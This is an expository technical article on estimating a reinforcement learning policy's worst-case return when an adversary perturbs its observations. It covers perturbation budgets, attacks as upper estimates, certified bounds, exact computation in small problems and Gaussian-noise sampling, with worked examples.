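# Estimating a policy's worst-case value when its observations are perturbed

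## What the worst-case value is and why it is hard to measure

In reinforcement learning, a branch of machine learning, an agent learns by trial and error which actions earn the most reward. Its policy chooses each action based on what the agent observes, but those observations can be wrong because a sensor drifts, a camera image picks up noise, or an attacker tampers with the signal. The policy's worst-case value is the lowest average reward that observation errors of a limited size can cause. Calculating this value exactly is generally infeasible when the policy is a neural network, so researchers estimate it, using quite different methods.

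### Policies and their value

The usual model of such a task is a Markov decision process. It has a set of states, a set of actions, a reward for each step, and a transition rule $p(s'|s,a)$, which gives the probability that the environment moves from state $s$ to state $s'$ when the agent takes action $a$. "Markov" means that this probability depends only on the current state and action. A policy $\pi$ gives the probability $\pi(a|s)$ that the agent takes action $a$ when it observes state $s$.

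Each run of the task, or episode, yields a sequence of rewards $r_0, r_1, r_2$ and so on. The return adds them up, with a discount factor $\gamma$ between 0 and 1 that shrinks later rewards:

$$G = \sum_{t=0}^{\infty} \gamma^t r_t$$

With $\gamma = 0.99$, a reward a hundred steps away counts for about 37% of the same reward now. Wu, Wang and colleagues (2025), in *Enhancing Security in Deep Reinforcement Learning*, a survey of attacks on learning agents, give the textbook definitions of two averages of this return. The value function $V$ is the expected return from a state, and the action-value function $Q$ is the expected return if the agent first takes a given action there and follows its policy afterwards:

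$$V^{\pi}(s) = \mathbb{E}_{\pi}[G \mid s_0 = s], \qquad Q^{\pi}(s,a) = \mathbb{E}_{\pi}[G \mid s_0 = s, a_0 = a]$$

Averaging $V$ over the possible starting states gives a single score for the policy. When the observations are correct, that score is the policy's natural value. (Experiments mostly report the plain sum of rewards over an episode, without the discount.)

DQN (deep Q-network) trains a neural network to approximate $Q$ and then takes the action with the highest output. PPO (proximal policy optimisation) trains the policy network directly and keeps each update small. MuJoCo is a physics simulator in which robots such as the one-legged Hopper learn to move using continuous motor commands. The Atari benchmark consists of old video games such as Pong, with screen images as observations and a few joystick moves as actions.

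### Wrong observations in an unchanged world

A car that plans its route from GPS coordinates may hit a wall if the coordinates are wrong, because the policy picks an action that would suit the place where the car seems to be, and the car carries it out where it really is. *Robust Deep Reinforcement Learning against Adversarial Perturbations on State Observations* (Zhang, Chen and colleagues, 2020) uses this example to introduce its model of the problem, which most later work has adopted. In this model, an adversary $\nu$ maps each true state $s$ to the observation $\nu(s)$ shown to the agent. The agent draws its action from $\pi(a|\nu(s))$, and the environment then moves on from the true state $s$. The adversary can represent the worst pattern of sensor error as well as a deliberate attacker.

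A change of this kind, to the observation alone, is a state perturbation. It is easily confused with the problem studied in robust Markov decision processes, where the agent sees the true state but the transitions can be worse than expected. On an icy road, for example, a car knows its position but its brakes are less effective. Zhang, Chen and colleagues (2021) point out in *Robust Reinforcement Learning on State Observations with Learned Optimal Adversary* that "robust reinforcement learning" often refers to this other problem, and a policy that copes with changes in mass or friction may not cope with a bad sensor.

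The partially observable Markov decision process, an established model for agents that see the world imperfectly, assigns fixed probabilities to the observations that each state can produce. This works for ordinary noise, but Zhang and colleagues (2020) argue that it cannot express the worst case, because the worst error in a state depends on how the policy would respond to it.

### How large an error counts

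An adversary with no limits would make the question trivial, since it could show the agent anything at all. The perturbation set $B(s)$ therefore contains all the observations that the adversary may show when the true state is $s$. Most researchers define it by a distance:

$$B(s) = \{\hat{s} : \|\hat{s} - s\|_p \le \epsilon\}$$

The perturbation budget is $\epsilon$, and $p$ determines how distance is measured. Under the $\ell_\infty$ norm, every coordinate of the observation may shift by up to $\epsilon$ at the same time. The $\ell_2$ norm limits the straight-line distance, so a large shift in one coordinate leaves less for the rest. The 2020 experiments of Zhang and colleagues use an $\ell_\infty$ budget of 0.075 for Hopper, on coordinates rescaled to a common range of variation, and 1/255 for Atari, which is one step on a 256-level brightness scale.

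The choice of norm greatly affects how strong an attack a given budget allows. Hopper's observation has 11 coordinates, so an $\ell_\infty$ budget of 0.075 allows a straight-line ($\ell_2$) shift of up to $0.075\sqrt{11}$, or about 0.25. For Humanoid, a simulated robot whose observation has 376 coordinates, the same budget allows about 1.45. An $\ell_2$ budget of 0.075 would limit the shift to 0.075 in both cases, a far weaker attack.

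Budgets also differ in the stretch of time they cover. The ones above apply afresh at every step. Kumar, Levine and Feizi (2021), in *Policy Smoothing for Provably Robust Reinforcement Learning*, instead give the adversary one budget for the whole episode. If $\delta_t$ is the shift at step $t$, they require

$$\sqrt{\sum_t \|\delta_t\|_2^2} \le \epsilon$$

and leave it to the adversary how to spread the total. In Pong it can save its budget for the moments when the ball is close to the paddle. Li, Panda and Xiang (2026), in *Certifying Lower Bounds for Risk-Sensitive Reinforcement Learning under Adversarial State Perturbations*, use the same kind of limit with other norms. A per-step shift of 0.25, kept up for 1,000 steps, would come to about 7.9 on this scale, so a whole-episode budget of 0.25 and a per-step budget of 0.25 describe very different opponents.

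None of these sets is especially realistic. In *Beyond L∞-Norm Sets*, Chen, Liu and Katz (2026) trained a PPO policy on Hopper and added a constant to one coordinate of its observations at a time. Without perturbation, the policy earned about 3,548 per episode. Adding 0.4 to the reading of the torso's angular velocity cut this to 415, while adding 0.4 to the torso's angle did no harm (3,584). A uniform budget allows the same error in both readings. Most of the literature still fixes the budget first and then estimates how far the policy's return can fall. Chen, Liu and Katz instead fix a tolerable loss and look for the largest perturbation set that stays within it. *Robustness Analysis of POMDP Policies to Observation Perturbations* (2026) does something similar for partially observable problems, looking for the largest tolerable error in the observation probabilities.

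### The definition

For a fixed policy $\pi$, write $\pi\circ\nu$ for the policy as it behaves when the adversary $\nu$ supplies its observations. With a per-step budget, the worst-case value from state $s$ is

$$V^{\pi}_{\mathrm{worst}}(s) = \min_{\nu}\; V^{\pi\circ\nu}(s), \quad \text{where } \nu(x) \in B(x) \text{ for every state } x$$

The policy stays fixed while the adversary searches for its weak points, which makes the problem much simpler than training a robust agent, where both can change. Zhang and colleagues showed in 2020 that, for a fixed policy, a single deterministic adversary minimises the value in every state, and that a worst-case version of the Bellman equation (the standard recursion for computing $V$) determines this minimum. A budget for the whole episode complicates the problem because the adversary must track how much it has used. Kumar and colleagues let the adversary's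 choices depend on the entire history of the episode.

A policy can lose all of its natural value when its observations are perturbed. In their 2021 paper, Zhang and colleagues computed the best policy exactly, without a neural network, for a small grid with a goal worth +1 and several traps worth −1. With correct observations, the agent walks to the goal. They then let an adversary report a neighbouring cell in place of the true one. Under the optimal adversary, the agent repeatedly walks into a trap and never reaches the goal. Neural networks are sensitive to small changes in their input, but that is evidently only part of the problem, because a policy that is optimal for correct observations can still fail when an observation is off by one cell.

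### Why the minimum is hard to find

The grid has few cells, and each has at most four neighbours, so a computer can try every perturbation. This is impossible on Hopper, where observations are continuous and every perturbation set contains infinitely many points. Checking only the corners of the $\ell_\infty$ box can miss the worst point, which need not be a corner. There can also be too many corners to check. Hopper's box has a manageable 2,048, but Humanoid's has about $10^{113}$.

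The worst perturbation need not lie at a corner of the box, because the policy is a neural network whose output can rise and fall several times as the observation moves across the box. The optimisation is therefore non-convex, and a gradient-based search can stop at a local minimum and miss a much lower one elsewhere. If the search finds no harmful perturbation, one may still exist.

Scoring an adversary also requires knowing which states the agent will reach under its influence, and in most tasks no explicit transition rule $p$ is available. Chen and colleagues note that computing those states takes both a model of the environment and an explicit formula for the attacked policy, but the adversary is specified only by a limit on what it may do, not by a formula. One can instead run the attacked policy and observe the states it reaches, but each candidate adversary needs new runs.

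The fourth obstacle is that harm accumulates. A false reading that tips a hopping robot slightly forward may not reduce the reward at that step, but may lead to a fall that ends the episode twenty steps later. The most damaging shift at a given moment is therefore often not the one that most reduces the immediate reward. Several attacks account for future reward by choosing the shift that leads to the action with the lowest $Q$. But the ordinary $Q^{\pi}$ is calculated as if all later observations were correct, so it includes the effect of only one false reading, whereas a real adversary can also falsify later observations.

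### Upper estimates and lower bounds

Since the worst-case value is a minimum over all adversaries, the expected return under any single one of them cannot lie below it. Every attack thus supplies an upper estimate, and a weak attack supplies a flattering one. The 2020 results of Zhang and colleagues for an ordinary PPO policy on Hopper give a sense of the scale (each figure is an average over 50 episodes):

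| Observations | Average reward |
|---|---|
| Correct | 3,168 |
| Random shifts within the budget | 2,915 |
| Attack guided by the value network from training | 1,799 |
| Attack that changes the action as much as possible | 1,505 |
| The previous attack combined with a specially trained $Q$ network | 734 |

Testing only random shifts would have shown a loss of 8%, while the best attack in the table caused a loss of 77% on the same policy with the same budget. Even 734 is only the lowest value that these attacks found, not the worst-case value. A year later, on two other MuJoCo robots, Zhang and colleagues compared one of their strong attacks with an adversary trained by reinforcement learning. The older attack brought the robots almost to a standstill, leaving a small positive reward, while the trained adversary made them run backwards, which produced a large negative reward.

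Trying more attacks can lower an upper estimate of the worst-case value, but it can never certify that nothing worse exists. Li and colleagues give this as the reason for seeking guarantees, because defences that hold against known attacks tend to fail against the next one, and only a lower bound covers attacks not yet found. The usual way to get a lower bound is relaxation, which enlarges the adversary's set of options until the minimisation becomes tractable. The minimum over the larger set cannot be higher than the true minimum, so it is a valid lower bound, but it may be far below the true value.

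An inequality from Andam, Bentahar and Hedabou (2026), in *A Unified and Constrained View of Regularization-Based Robust Reinforcement Learning*, shows how far. It corrects an earlier result of Zhang and his co-authors, and it limits the gap between natural and worst-case value:

$$\text{natural value} - \text{worst-case value} \;\le\; \frac{2R_{\max}}{(1-\gamma)^2}\,\bar{D}$$

Here $R_{\max}$ is the largest reward, in absolute value, that a single step can give. $\bar{D}$ is the total variation distance between the policy's action probabilities with and without the attack, averaged over the states that the unattacked policy visits. It ranges from 0 (identical) to 1 (no overlap). The worst attack is unknown, but the inequality still holds if we substitute, in each state, the allowed shift that changes the action probabilities most. With $\gamma = 0.99$, the factor in front of $\bar{D}$ is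 $20{,}000\,R_{\max}$. Two returns can differ by at most $200\,R_{\max}$, so once $\bar{D}$ passes 0.01, the bound exceeds any possible difference and gives no information.

The worst-case value lies between the best lower bound and the best upper estimate, provided that both refer to the same policy and the same perturbation set. For example, Chen and colleagues note that guarantees based on added random noise hold for the noisy version of the policy, not the original. Some estimates are neither lower bounds nor upper estimates. A neural network trained to predict the worst-case value can err in either direction, and there is no way to tell which from its output alone.

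### What an estimate costs

Methods that look equally good in theory can differ greatly in the resources they need. One measure is the number of environment steps a method takes, in a simulator or on the real robot. Another is the number of network evaluations, or passes through the policy network, which can be large when a method searches for the worst observation at every step. Some methods also have to train an extra network, such as an adversary or a second value function. Wall-clock time reflects all of these, along with the hardware and the quality of the code, so it is the most practical measure but also the hardest to compare across setups.

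In *Robust Policy Optimization via Adversarial Importance Sampling*, Andam, Bentahar and Hedabou (2026) used the HalfCheetah robot to time several methods that build worst-case estimates into training. For a method that trains an adversary alongside the agent, collecting and processing data from the environment took 62% of the time. For one that trains no adversary and computes bounds on the network's outputs, the environment took 17% and the bounds took 27%. Separately, testing the finished agents from six training methods against a large collection of learned adversaries took about 8,292 CPU-hours per environment, or 345 days on a single processor.

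## Exact computation in small problems

When a task has few enough states to list and its transition probabilities are available, a computer can calculate a policy's worst-case value exactly, without training a network or running an attack. Few tasks of practical interest are that small, but most methods for larger tasks approximate some step of this calculation, so it helps to understand the full calculation first.

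### The state-adversarial model

Zhang and colleagues called their 2020 model a state-adversarial Markov decision process. It adds the perturbation sets $B$ to an ordinary Markov decision process with states $S$, actions $A$ and rewards $R$. In a small problem, $B(s)$ is a list of the states that the adversary may report when the true state is $s$.

Even then, there are far too many adversaries to try one by one. On a grid of 100 cells with five allowed observations per cell, there are $5^{100}$ of them, or about $10^{70}$. However, the fixed policy and the environment together form an ordinary Markov decision process for the adversary, in which its actions are the observations it shows and its reward is the agent's loss. This is why reinforcement learning can train an adversary, and why some deterministic adversary without memory is as strong as any other.

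The worst-case value can therefore be built up one step at a time. Given any table of values $V$, the worst-case Bellman operator $\mathcal{L}$ produces a new one:

$$(\mathcal{L}V)(s) = \min_{\hat{s} \in B(s)} \sum_{a} \pi(a|\hat{s}) \sum_{s'} p(s'|s,a)\,\big[R(s,a,s') + \gamma V(s')\big]$$

The inner sum is the expected reward for taking action $a$ in the true state $s$, plus the discounted value of the next state. The outer sum averages this over the actions the policy might take when it observes $\hat{s}$, and the minimum selects the observation that gives the lowest value. An observation affects the value only through the action it leads to, so a version for deterministic policies takes the minimum over the actions that the allowed observations can produce.

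Zhang and colleagues proved that $\mathcal{L}$ is a contraction. If two tables of values differ by at most $d$ in any state, applying $\mathcal{L}$ to both gives tables that differ by at most $\gamma d$. For a given observation, the rewards are the same for both tables, so the results can differ only in the future values, which the formula averages and multiplies by $\gamma$. Taking the minimum over observations cannot increase the difference. Applying $\mathcal{L}$ repeatedly therefore brings any starting table to the same limit, which is the worst-case value in every state.

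### What the calculation costs

One pass through all the states is called a sweep. In the published algorithm, each state requires a loop over its allowed observations, the actions and the possible next states, so a sweep takes about

$$|S| \times |B| \times |A| \times |S|$$

multiplications, where $|B|$ is the number of allowed observations per state. The sum over next states does not depend on the observation, however, so a program can calculate it once for each state and action and reuse it. This reduces the cost to about $|S||A|(|S|+|B|)$. For the 100-cell grid with four actions, that means 42,000 multiplications instead of 200,000. Evaluating the same policy without an adversary takes about 40,000, so the worst case costs hardly any more.

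Reducing the error to a thousandth of its initial size takes at most 66 sweeps when the discount factor $\gamma$ is 0.9 and 688 when it is 0.99. In practice the algorithm stops when no value changes by more than a chosen threshold, but at $\gamma = 0.99$ the remaining error can still be 99 times that threshold. If rewards are never negative, values that start at zero rise towards the worst-case value, so stopping early gives a lower bound. Values that start at the highest possible return fall towards it and give an upper bound.

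*Optimal Attack and Defense for Reinforcement Learning* (2023) extends the construction to attackers who can also tamper with the agent's actions. It shows that planning finds the optimal attack in polynomial time, meaning that the time grows as a fixed power of the problem's size. The result also covers policies with memory, but the problem's size then includes a table of what the policy does after every possible history, and the number of histories grows exponentially with their length. The number of states is a similar obstacle for robots, since dividing each of Hopper's 11 coordinates into only ten levels would give 100 billion states.

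### A two-state example

Suppose a task has two states, L and R, and two actions with the same names. The action that matches the state earns a reward of 1, and the other earns 0. Whatever the agent does, the next state is L or R with equal probability, and the discount factor is 0.9. A policy that always chooses the action matching its observation earns 1 at every step when observations are correct, so its natural value is $1/(1-0.9) = 10$.

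If the adversary may swap both observations, it always reports the wrong state, so the agent always picks the wrong action and the worst-case value is 0.

Now suppose the adversary may report R when the state is L, but must report R truthfully. Starting from zero, the first sweep gives 0 for L and 1 for R. Their average is 0.5, which discounting reduces to 0.45, so the second sweep gives 0.45 and 1.45. The third gives 0.855 and 1.855. After 59 sweeps, both values are within 0.01 of their limits, 4.5 for L and 5.5 for R. Another sweep would leave these limits unchanged, because their average of 5 discounts to 4.5, and adding the reward of 0 in L and 1 in R gives 4.5 and 5.5 again.

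If a faulty sensor instead swaps each reading at random half the time, the policy earns 0.5 per step on average, for a value of 5. The sensor can produce the same readings as the adversary that reduced the value to 0, but it produces them at random rather than when they do the most harm. Anyone who tested the policy with random swaps alone would wrongly conclude that it keeps half its value in the worst case.

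Neither this example nor the 2021 grid with traps by Zhang and colleagues uses a neural network. They call such a failure an intrinsic weakness of the policy, as opposed to a weakness of the network that represents it. They give the agent's return on the grid under attack as minus infinity, which must be the undiscounted sum of the penalties for repeatedly walking into a trap. With their discount factor of 0.9, even a penalty of 1 at every step would add up to only −10.

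### Why there may be no best policy

Evaluating a fixed policy is always well defined, but finding the most robust policy may not be. In an ordinary Markov decision process, some stationary policy (one that depends only on the current observation) is best from every starting state. Zhang and colleagues showed in 2020 that there may be no such policy when an adversary perturbs the observations.

Their example has three states arranged in a circle and two actions, stay and move on. The agent earns 1 for moving out of $S_1$, and 1 for each step that it stays in $S_2$ or $S_3$. All other choices earn nothing. With correct observations and a discount factor of 0.99, the best policy leaves $S_1$ and then stays put, which is worth 100 from any state. The adversary may report any of the three states at any time, and the worst-case values are then:

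| Policy | Starting in $S_1$ | Starting in $S_2$ | Starting in $S_3$ |
|---|---|---|---|
| Best policy for correct observations | 0 | 0 | 0 |
| Stay or move on at random | 50 | 50 | 50 |
| Always stay | 0 | 100 | 100 |
| Always move on | 33.7 | 33.0 | 33.3 |

Ignoring the observations is better than trusting them, but no stationary policy is best from every state. To be worth 100 from $S_2$ and $S_3$, a policy has to stay whatever it observes, because the adversary would exploit any observation that sometimes makes it move. Such a policy never leaves $S_1$ and earns nothing from there, whereas choosing at random is worth 50.

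Memory helps an agent that knows it starts in $S_1$, because it can move on at the first step and then stay, which is worth 100 no matter what the adversary shows. But an agent that starts in $S_2$ should stay from the beginning. If the agent does not know where it started, and the adversary shows the same observation in both cases, no first action is right for both. Kaplowitz, Bohnet Zurcher and colleagues (2026), in *Epsilon-Nash Equilibria in History-Dependent SA-MDPs*, use this example to prove that even a policy with full memory need not be best from every starting state, a question the 2020 paper left open. They also prove that a finite problem has a best policy if the probabilities of the starting states are fixed. Their algorithm approximates this policy by treating the problem as a game between agent and adversary, and they ran it on small games and on the Atari game Freeway, looking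 12 steps ahead.

### A bound from the action probabilities

The exact calculation needs the transition probabilities. Zhang and colleagues also proved a bound on the loss that does without them and looks only at how much the policy's action probabilities change:

$$\max_s \big\{V^{\pi}(s) - V^{\pi}_{\mathrm{worst}}(s)\big\} \;\le\; \alpha \, \max_{s}\max_{\hat{s} \in B(s)} D_{\mathrm{TV}}\big(\pi(\cdot|s), \pi(\cdot|\hat{s})\big)$$

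$$\alpha = 2\left[1 + \frac{\gamma}{(1-\gamma)^2}\right] R_{\max}$$

$D_{\mathrm{TV}}$ is again the total variation distance. This bound uses the distance's largest value in any state, whereas the corrected version by Andam, Bentahar and Hedabou uses an average. If the policy behaves identically on every allowed observation, as the random policy in the three-state example does, the bound correctly gives a loss of zero.

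The bound loosens quickly as $\gamma$ approaches 1. At $\gamma = 0.99$, the constant $\alpha$ is 19,802 times the largest reward. In the two-state example at this discount, consider a policy that follows its observation 51% of the time and does the opposite otherwise. Its value is 51 with correct observations and 49 when the adversary swaps both, a loss of 2. A swapped observation changes the policy's action probabilities from 51/49 to 49/51, a distance of 0.02, so the bound allows a loss of 396, although no policy in this task can have a value above 100.

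Like the corrected version, the bound is informative only if the distance stays below about 0.01, but here that has to hold in every state. A robot policy that draws a motor command from a Gaussian distribution would meet this severe condition only if perturbations moved the mean by less than about 2.5% of the standard deviation. For a policy that always takes the action with the highest $Q$, the distance is either 0 or 1, so the policy meets the condition only if perturbations never change its action.

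The published constant is slightly too small because the proof leaves out a factor of $1/(1-\gamma)$ in its first term, and restoring that factor gives the corrected constant. Some tasks come close to the corrected bound. For example, if a single wrong action leads to a state where the reward is $-R_{\max}$ at every later step, even a tiny chance of taking that action at each step greatly lowers the policy's value. The bound has been more useful for training policies than for measuring their worst-case value. Zhang and colleagues used it to justify a penalty on policies whose action probabilities change when the observation does.

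### How much error a policy can tolerate

For partially observable problems, *Robustness Analysis of POMDP Policies to Observation Perturbations* solves the inverse problem of finding the largest error that keeps the loss acceptable. The error size $\delta$ is the largest change in any observation probability in the sensor model. It differs from the budget $\epsilon$, which limits how far a reading may be from the truth.

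In the two-state example with a discount of 0.9, suppose the sensor is right 95% of the time. The policy that trusts it then has a value of 9.5. An error of size $\delta$ can reduce the sensor's accuracy by $\delta$, which lowers the policy's value by $10\delta$, so an acceptable loss of 1 corresponds to $\delta = 0.1$.

Larger problems need a binary search over $\delta$. A larger $\delta$ only adds possible errors, so the worst-case value never rises as $\delta$ grows. The algorithm computes the worst-case value at the midpoint of the range from 0 to 1, discards the half that cannot contain the answer, and repeats with the remaining half. About 24 halvings are enough for the paper's tolerance of $10^{-7}$. Each halving requires a worst-case evaluation much like the one above, except that the adversary cannot choose an observation outright. It can only shift the observation probabilities,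 within limits, towards the observations that lead to the lowest value.

The difficulty of this evaluation depends on whether the error probabilities can change during a run. In one of the paper's examples, a rover measures the grain size and then the texture of a patch of sand to decide whether to cross it. It can cross large, smooth grains or small, angular ones, but gets stuck in the other combinations. Suppose the grains are actually large and angular. A false reading of "smooth" sends the rover into the sand if it has correctly read "large", but keeps it out if it has wrongly read "small". An adversary that must keep the error probabilities constant cannot do the most damage in both cases, but one that can change them based on earlier readings can. For a 10% loss, the tolerable $\delta$ is 0.1078 with constant error probabilities and 0.1006 with changing ones.

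Changing errors are worse for the rover than constant ones, but their worst case is easier to compute because the algorithm can minimise separately at each stage of the policy. This algorithm runs in polynomial time when the policy has a finite memory. For constant errors, no polynomial-time algorithm exists unless P = NP, which most computer scientists doubt. The tolerance computed for changing errors is never too large for constant errors, so it can safely be used for them too. In the experiments, the algorithm for changing errors solved a problem with 1.5 million states, counting the policy's memory, in about 31 minutes. The method for constant errors ran out of memory on a far smaller problem, which the algorithm for changing errors solved in about a hundredth of a second.

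Tolerances varied widely between tasks. In Tiger, a standard test problem in which an agent listens at two doors to find which one hides a tiger, changing the observation probabilities by 0.0031 was enough to reduce the value by 5%, and a change of 0.0469 was enough to reduce it by 85%. In RockSample, where a rover looks for valuable rocks on a five-by-five grid, a 5% loss required a change of 0.1413, and even the largest possible change reduced the value by no more than 35%. Tolerance can also differ between policies for the same task. In a factory inspection problem, one policy relied on a machine with 99% accuracy and another on a machine with about 90%. Both let through about one in a hundred faulty parts, but the second tolerated much more measurement error.

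These tolerances depend on the sensor model used in the analysis. The definition of $\delta$ allows changes only to the probabilities of observations that are already possible under the model. If the sensor is always right in the model, no probabilities can change, and the method gives the maximum tolerance of 1 for any policy, including the one in the two-state example that loses everything when an adversary swaps its observations.

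## Sampling perturbed observations with Gaussian noise

The exact calculation takes a minimum over every observation the adversary may show. When a robot has continuous sensor readings, there are infinitely many such observations, and the simplest alternative is to sample some at random. A program adds noise to the true observation many times, checks what the policy would do with each result, and keeps the worst. This requires no trained adversary or transition probabilities. The gap between the worst sample and the true minimum depends mainly on how many coordinates the observation has.

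### The procedure

The inputs are a true state $s$, a budget $\epsilon$, the policy $\pi$ and an estimate of its action-value function $Q$.

1. Draw $N$ noise vectors $\delta_1, \dots, \delta_N$ from a Gaussian distribution with mean zero and standard deviation $\sigma$ in every coordinate.
2. Bring each vector within the budget. For an $\ell_\infty$ budget, clip every coordinate to the range from $-\epsilon$ to $\epsilon$. For an $\ell_2$ budget, shrink any vector longer than $\epsilon$ to length $\epsilon$.
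3. Feed each perturbed observation $s+\delta_i$ to the policy and note the action it chooses.
4. Score each action in the true state, using $Q$.
5. Keep the lowest score:

$$\hat{m}_N(s) = \min_{i=1,\dots,N} Q\big(s, \pi(s+\delta_i)\big)$$

The draws do not depend on one another, so a computer can send them all through the networks as one batch. With 100 draws at each of 1,000 recorded states, the procedure needs 100,000 evaluations of the policy and as many of $Q$, but no new environment steps. Some algorithms, such as PPO, do not learn a $Q$ function, and the tester then has to train one first. (Building Gaussian noise into the policy itself is a separate technique, which yields certificates.)

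The result applies to a single state. To evaluate a whole episode, a tester can show the agent the worst draw at every step and measure the return. The noise search is then an attack, so the expected return under it is an upper estimate of the worst-case value, even if $Q$ is inaccurate. The sampled minimum alone may not be an upper estimate, because errors in $Q$ can push it below the worst-case value.

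### Why the score must use the true state

The adversary changes the agent's action but leaves the agent in the same state. Looking up the value of the perturbed observation would therefore give the wrong estimate, because it measures how good it would be to be in a different state.

The earlier two-state task shows how the shortcut can miss harm. The policy that trusts its observations has a natural value of 10 at a discount of 0.9. Suppose the true state is L and the adversary reports R. The agent chooses R, earns nothing at this step and earns the natural value from the next step on, so the score in the true state is $Q(L,R) = 0 + 0.9 \times 10 = 9$, a loss of 1. The score in the reported state is $Q(R,R) = 10$, which suggests no loss.

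The shortcut can also produce false alarms. In the three-state circle, the policy that always stays has a value of 100 in $S_2$ and 0 in $S_1$. If the adversary reports $S_1$ when the agent is in $S_2$, the agent still stays and loses nothing, even though the value of the reported state is 0.

*RORL* (Yang, Bai and colleagues, 2022) samples perturbed observations to make $Q$ smoother and more cautious near the data in offline reinforcement learning, where an agent learns from a fixed set of recorded data. It draws them from the ball of allowed observations around each recorded state $s$. One part of the training loss compares $Q(\hat{s},a)$ with $Q(s,a)$ for the recorded action $a$, at the perturbed observation $\hat{s}$ where the mismatch is worst. This part penalises overestimates at least as heavily as underestimates, because an offline agent cannot try an action to find out that its value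 was overestimated. Another part evaluates the policy's action for $\hat{s}$ in $\hat{s}$ itself and lowers the value where several $Q$ networks disagree. Neither part computes $Q(s,\pi(\hat{s}))$, so although both are useful in training, neither estimates a worst-case value.

To test the idea, Yang and colleagues attacked an existing offline method, CQL (conservative Q-learning), on the Walker2d robot. The attack used gradient steps rather than sampling to find the shift that most changed the action probabilities, with budgets up to 0.15. Adding the smoothing loss to CQL preserved much more of its performance, especially at the larger budgets. Their main benchmark scores, such as 102.4 for RORL against 79.5 for CQL on one Walker2d dataset, were measured with correct observations, so they reflect only natural value.

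### How close the best draw comes

A simple case shows how the accuracy depends on the number of draws and the number of coordinates $d$. Suppose that, within an $\ell_2$ ball of radius $\epsilon$, the score changes linearly with the noise:

$$Q\big(s,\pi(s+\delta)\big) = Q\big(s,\pi(s)\big) + g\cdot\delta$$

The vector $g$ gives the slope of the score in each coordinate. The worst perturbation points opposite to $g$ and has the maximum allowed length $\epsilon$, which lowers the score by $\epsilon\|g\|_2$.

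Now take Gaussian noise with $\sigma = \epsilon/\sqrt{d}$, which makes the typical length of a noise vector about $\epsilon$. The change in score, $g\cdot\delta$, is then also Gaussian, with standard deviation $\epsilon\|g\|_2/\sqrt{d}$. Random noise spreads its length over all $d$ directions and only one of them matters. If $m_N$ is the expected maximum of $N$ draws from a standard normal distribution, the best of $N$ noise vectors achieves on average this share of the worst drop:

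$$\frac{m_N\,\epsilon\|g\|_2/\sqrt{d}}{\epsilon\|g\|_2} = \frac{m_N}{\sqrt{d}}$$

HalfCheetah and Walker2d have 17 coordinates, while a single 84 by 84 image from an Atari game has 7,056.

| Draws $N$ | $m_N$ | Share of worst drop, $d=17$ | Share of worst drop, $d=7{,}056$ |
|---|---|---|---|
| 10 | 1.54 | 37% | 1.8% |
| 100 | 2.51 | 61% | 3.0% |
| 1,000 | 3.24 | 79% | 3.9% |
| 10,000 | 3.85 | 93% | 4.6% |

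Increasing the number of draws from 100 to 10,000 raises the share for the image by less than two percentage points, because $m_N$ grows only about as fast as $\sqrt{2\ln N}$. The number of draws needed for the full drop therefore grows exponentially with $d$. Roughly one draw in 53,500 reaches the full drop with 17 coordinates, and fewer than one in $10^{1500}$ does with 7,056.

These figures are still too high, because they leave out step 2 of the procedure. A draw that reaches the full drop has a component of at least $\epsilon$ against $g$, plus noise in the other 16 directions, so it lies outside the ball. Its length is typically about $1.4\epsilon$, and shrinking it to $\epsilon$ leaves about three quarters of the worst drop. For the best of 100 draws, the same correction lowers the average from 61% to roughly 55%.

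Most experiments use an $\ell_\infty$ budget, for which uniform noise within the box is the natural choice. How close this gets to the worst case depends on how many coordinates affect the score. If only one of the 17 does, the most harmful of 100 draws produces, on average, 98% of the largest possible drop. If all 17 affect it equally, the figure is about 35%, because no draw is likely to push every coordinate far in the harmful direction. Drawing only from the corners of the box raises the 35% to about 60%. This helps because a linear score is always lowest at a corner, but a neural network's output may not be.

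With a real policy, the harmful observations may also form a small pocket instead of lying along a steady slope. If each draw has a one-in-a-thousand chance of landing in the pocket, 100 draws have less than a 10% chance of hitting it. After 300 harmless draws, a tester can be 95% confident that the noise produces a harmful observation less than 1% of the time. This bound helps in assessing a noisy sensor, but it is almost useless against an adversary, who needs to find only one harmful observation.

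### Errors in the other direction

A limited search tends to overestimate the minimum. Errors in $Q$ have the opposite effect, because taking the minimum tends to select scores that are too low. Suppose every allowed observation leads to an action worth 100, but the $Q$ network's estimates have independent errors with a standard deviation of 2. The lowest of 100 estimates will average about 95, and the lowest of 10,000 about 92.3. The true minimum is 100, so more draws make the estimate worse. In practice, similar actions tend to have similar errors, which reduces the bias but doesn't remove it.

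Randomness in the policy has the same effect. The sampling attack in *Robust off-policy Reinforcement Learning via Soft Constrained Adversary* (Nakanishi, Kubo and colleagues, 2024) draws one random action for each perturbed observation and scores that action. But the adversary chooses only the observation, and the agent then draws its own action, so the lowest score may come from a harmless observation that happened to be paired with a low-scoring action. Scoring the policy's average action reduces this problem but is an approximation. Averaging over several actions per observation also reduces it but requires more evaluations.

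The two kinds of error have opposite signs, so a sampled minimum can be above or below the true worst-case value. Running the attack in the environment replaces the estimated scores with real returns, which makes the result an upper estimate of that value.

### The soft minimum

The worst of $N$ draws takes no account of how often such a bad reading would occur. Nakanishi and colleagues were interested in engineering problems where something is known about the noise, for example that a sensor's errors are roughly Gaussian. They therefore begin with a noise distribution $p(\hat{s}|s)$ instead of a perturbation set. The adversary may favour harmful observations, but it pays for every departure from $p$. It chooses its own distribution $\nu$ to minimise

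$$\mathbb{E}_{\hat{s}\sim\nu}\big[Q(s,\pi(\hat{s}))\big] + \alpha\, D_{\mathrm{KL}}(\nu\,\|\,p)$$

$D_{\mathrm{KL}}$ is the Kullback–Leibler divergence, a standard measure of how far one probability distribution departs from another, and the temperature $\alpha$ sets the price. The solution multiplies the probability of each observation under $p$ by $\exp(-Q(s,\pi(\hat{s}))/\alpha)$ and rescales the result so that the probabilities add up to 1. With $N$ draws from $p$ and scores $q_1,\dots,q_N$, the estimate of the minimised quantity is the soft minimum:

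$$\mathrm{softmin}_\alpha = -\alpha \log\left(\frac{1}{N}\sum_{i=1}^{N} e^{-q_i/\alpha}\right)$$

Suppose five draws score 10, 9, 9, 8 and 2. Their mean is 7.6 and their minimum is 2. The soft minimum is 3.60 at temperature $\alpha = 1$ and 6.30 at $\alpha = 4$. It approaches the minimum as $\alpha$ falls towards zero and the mean as $\alpha$ grows.

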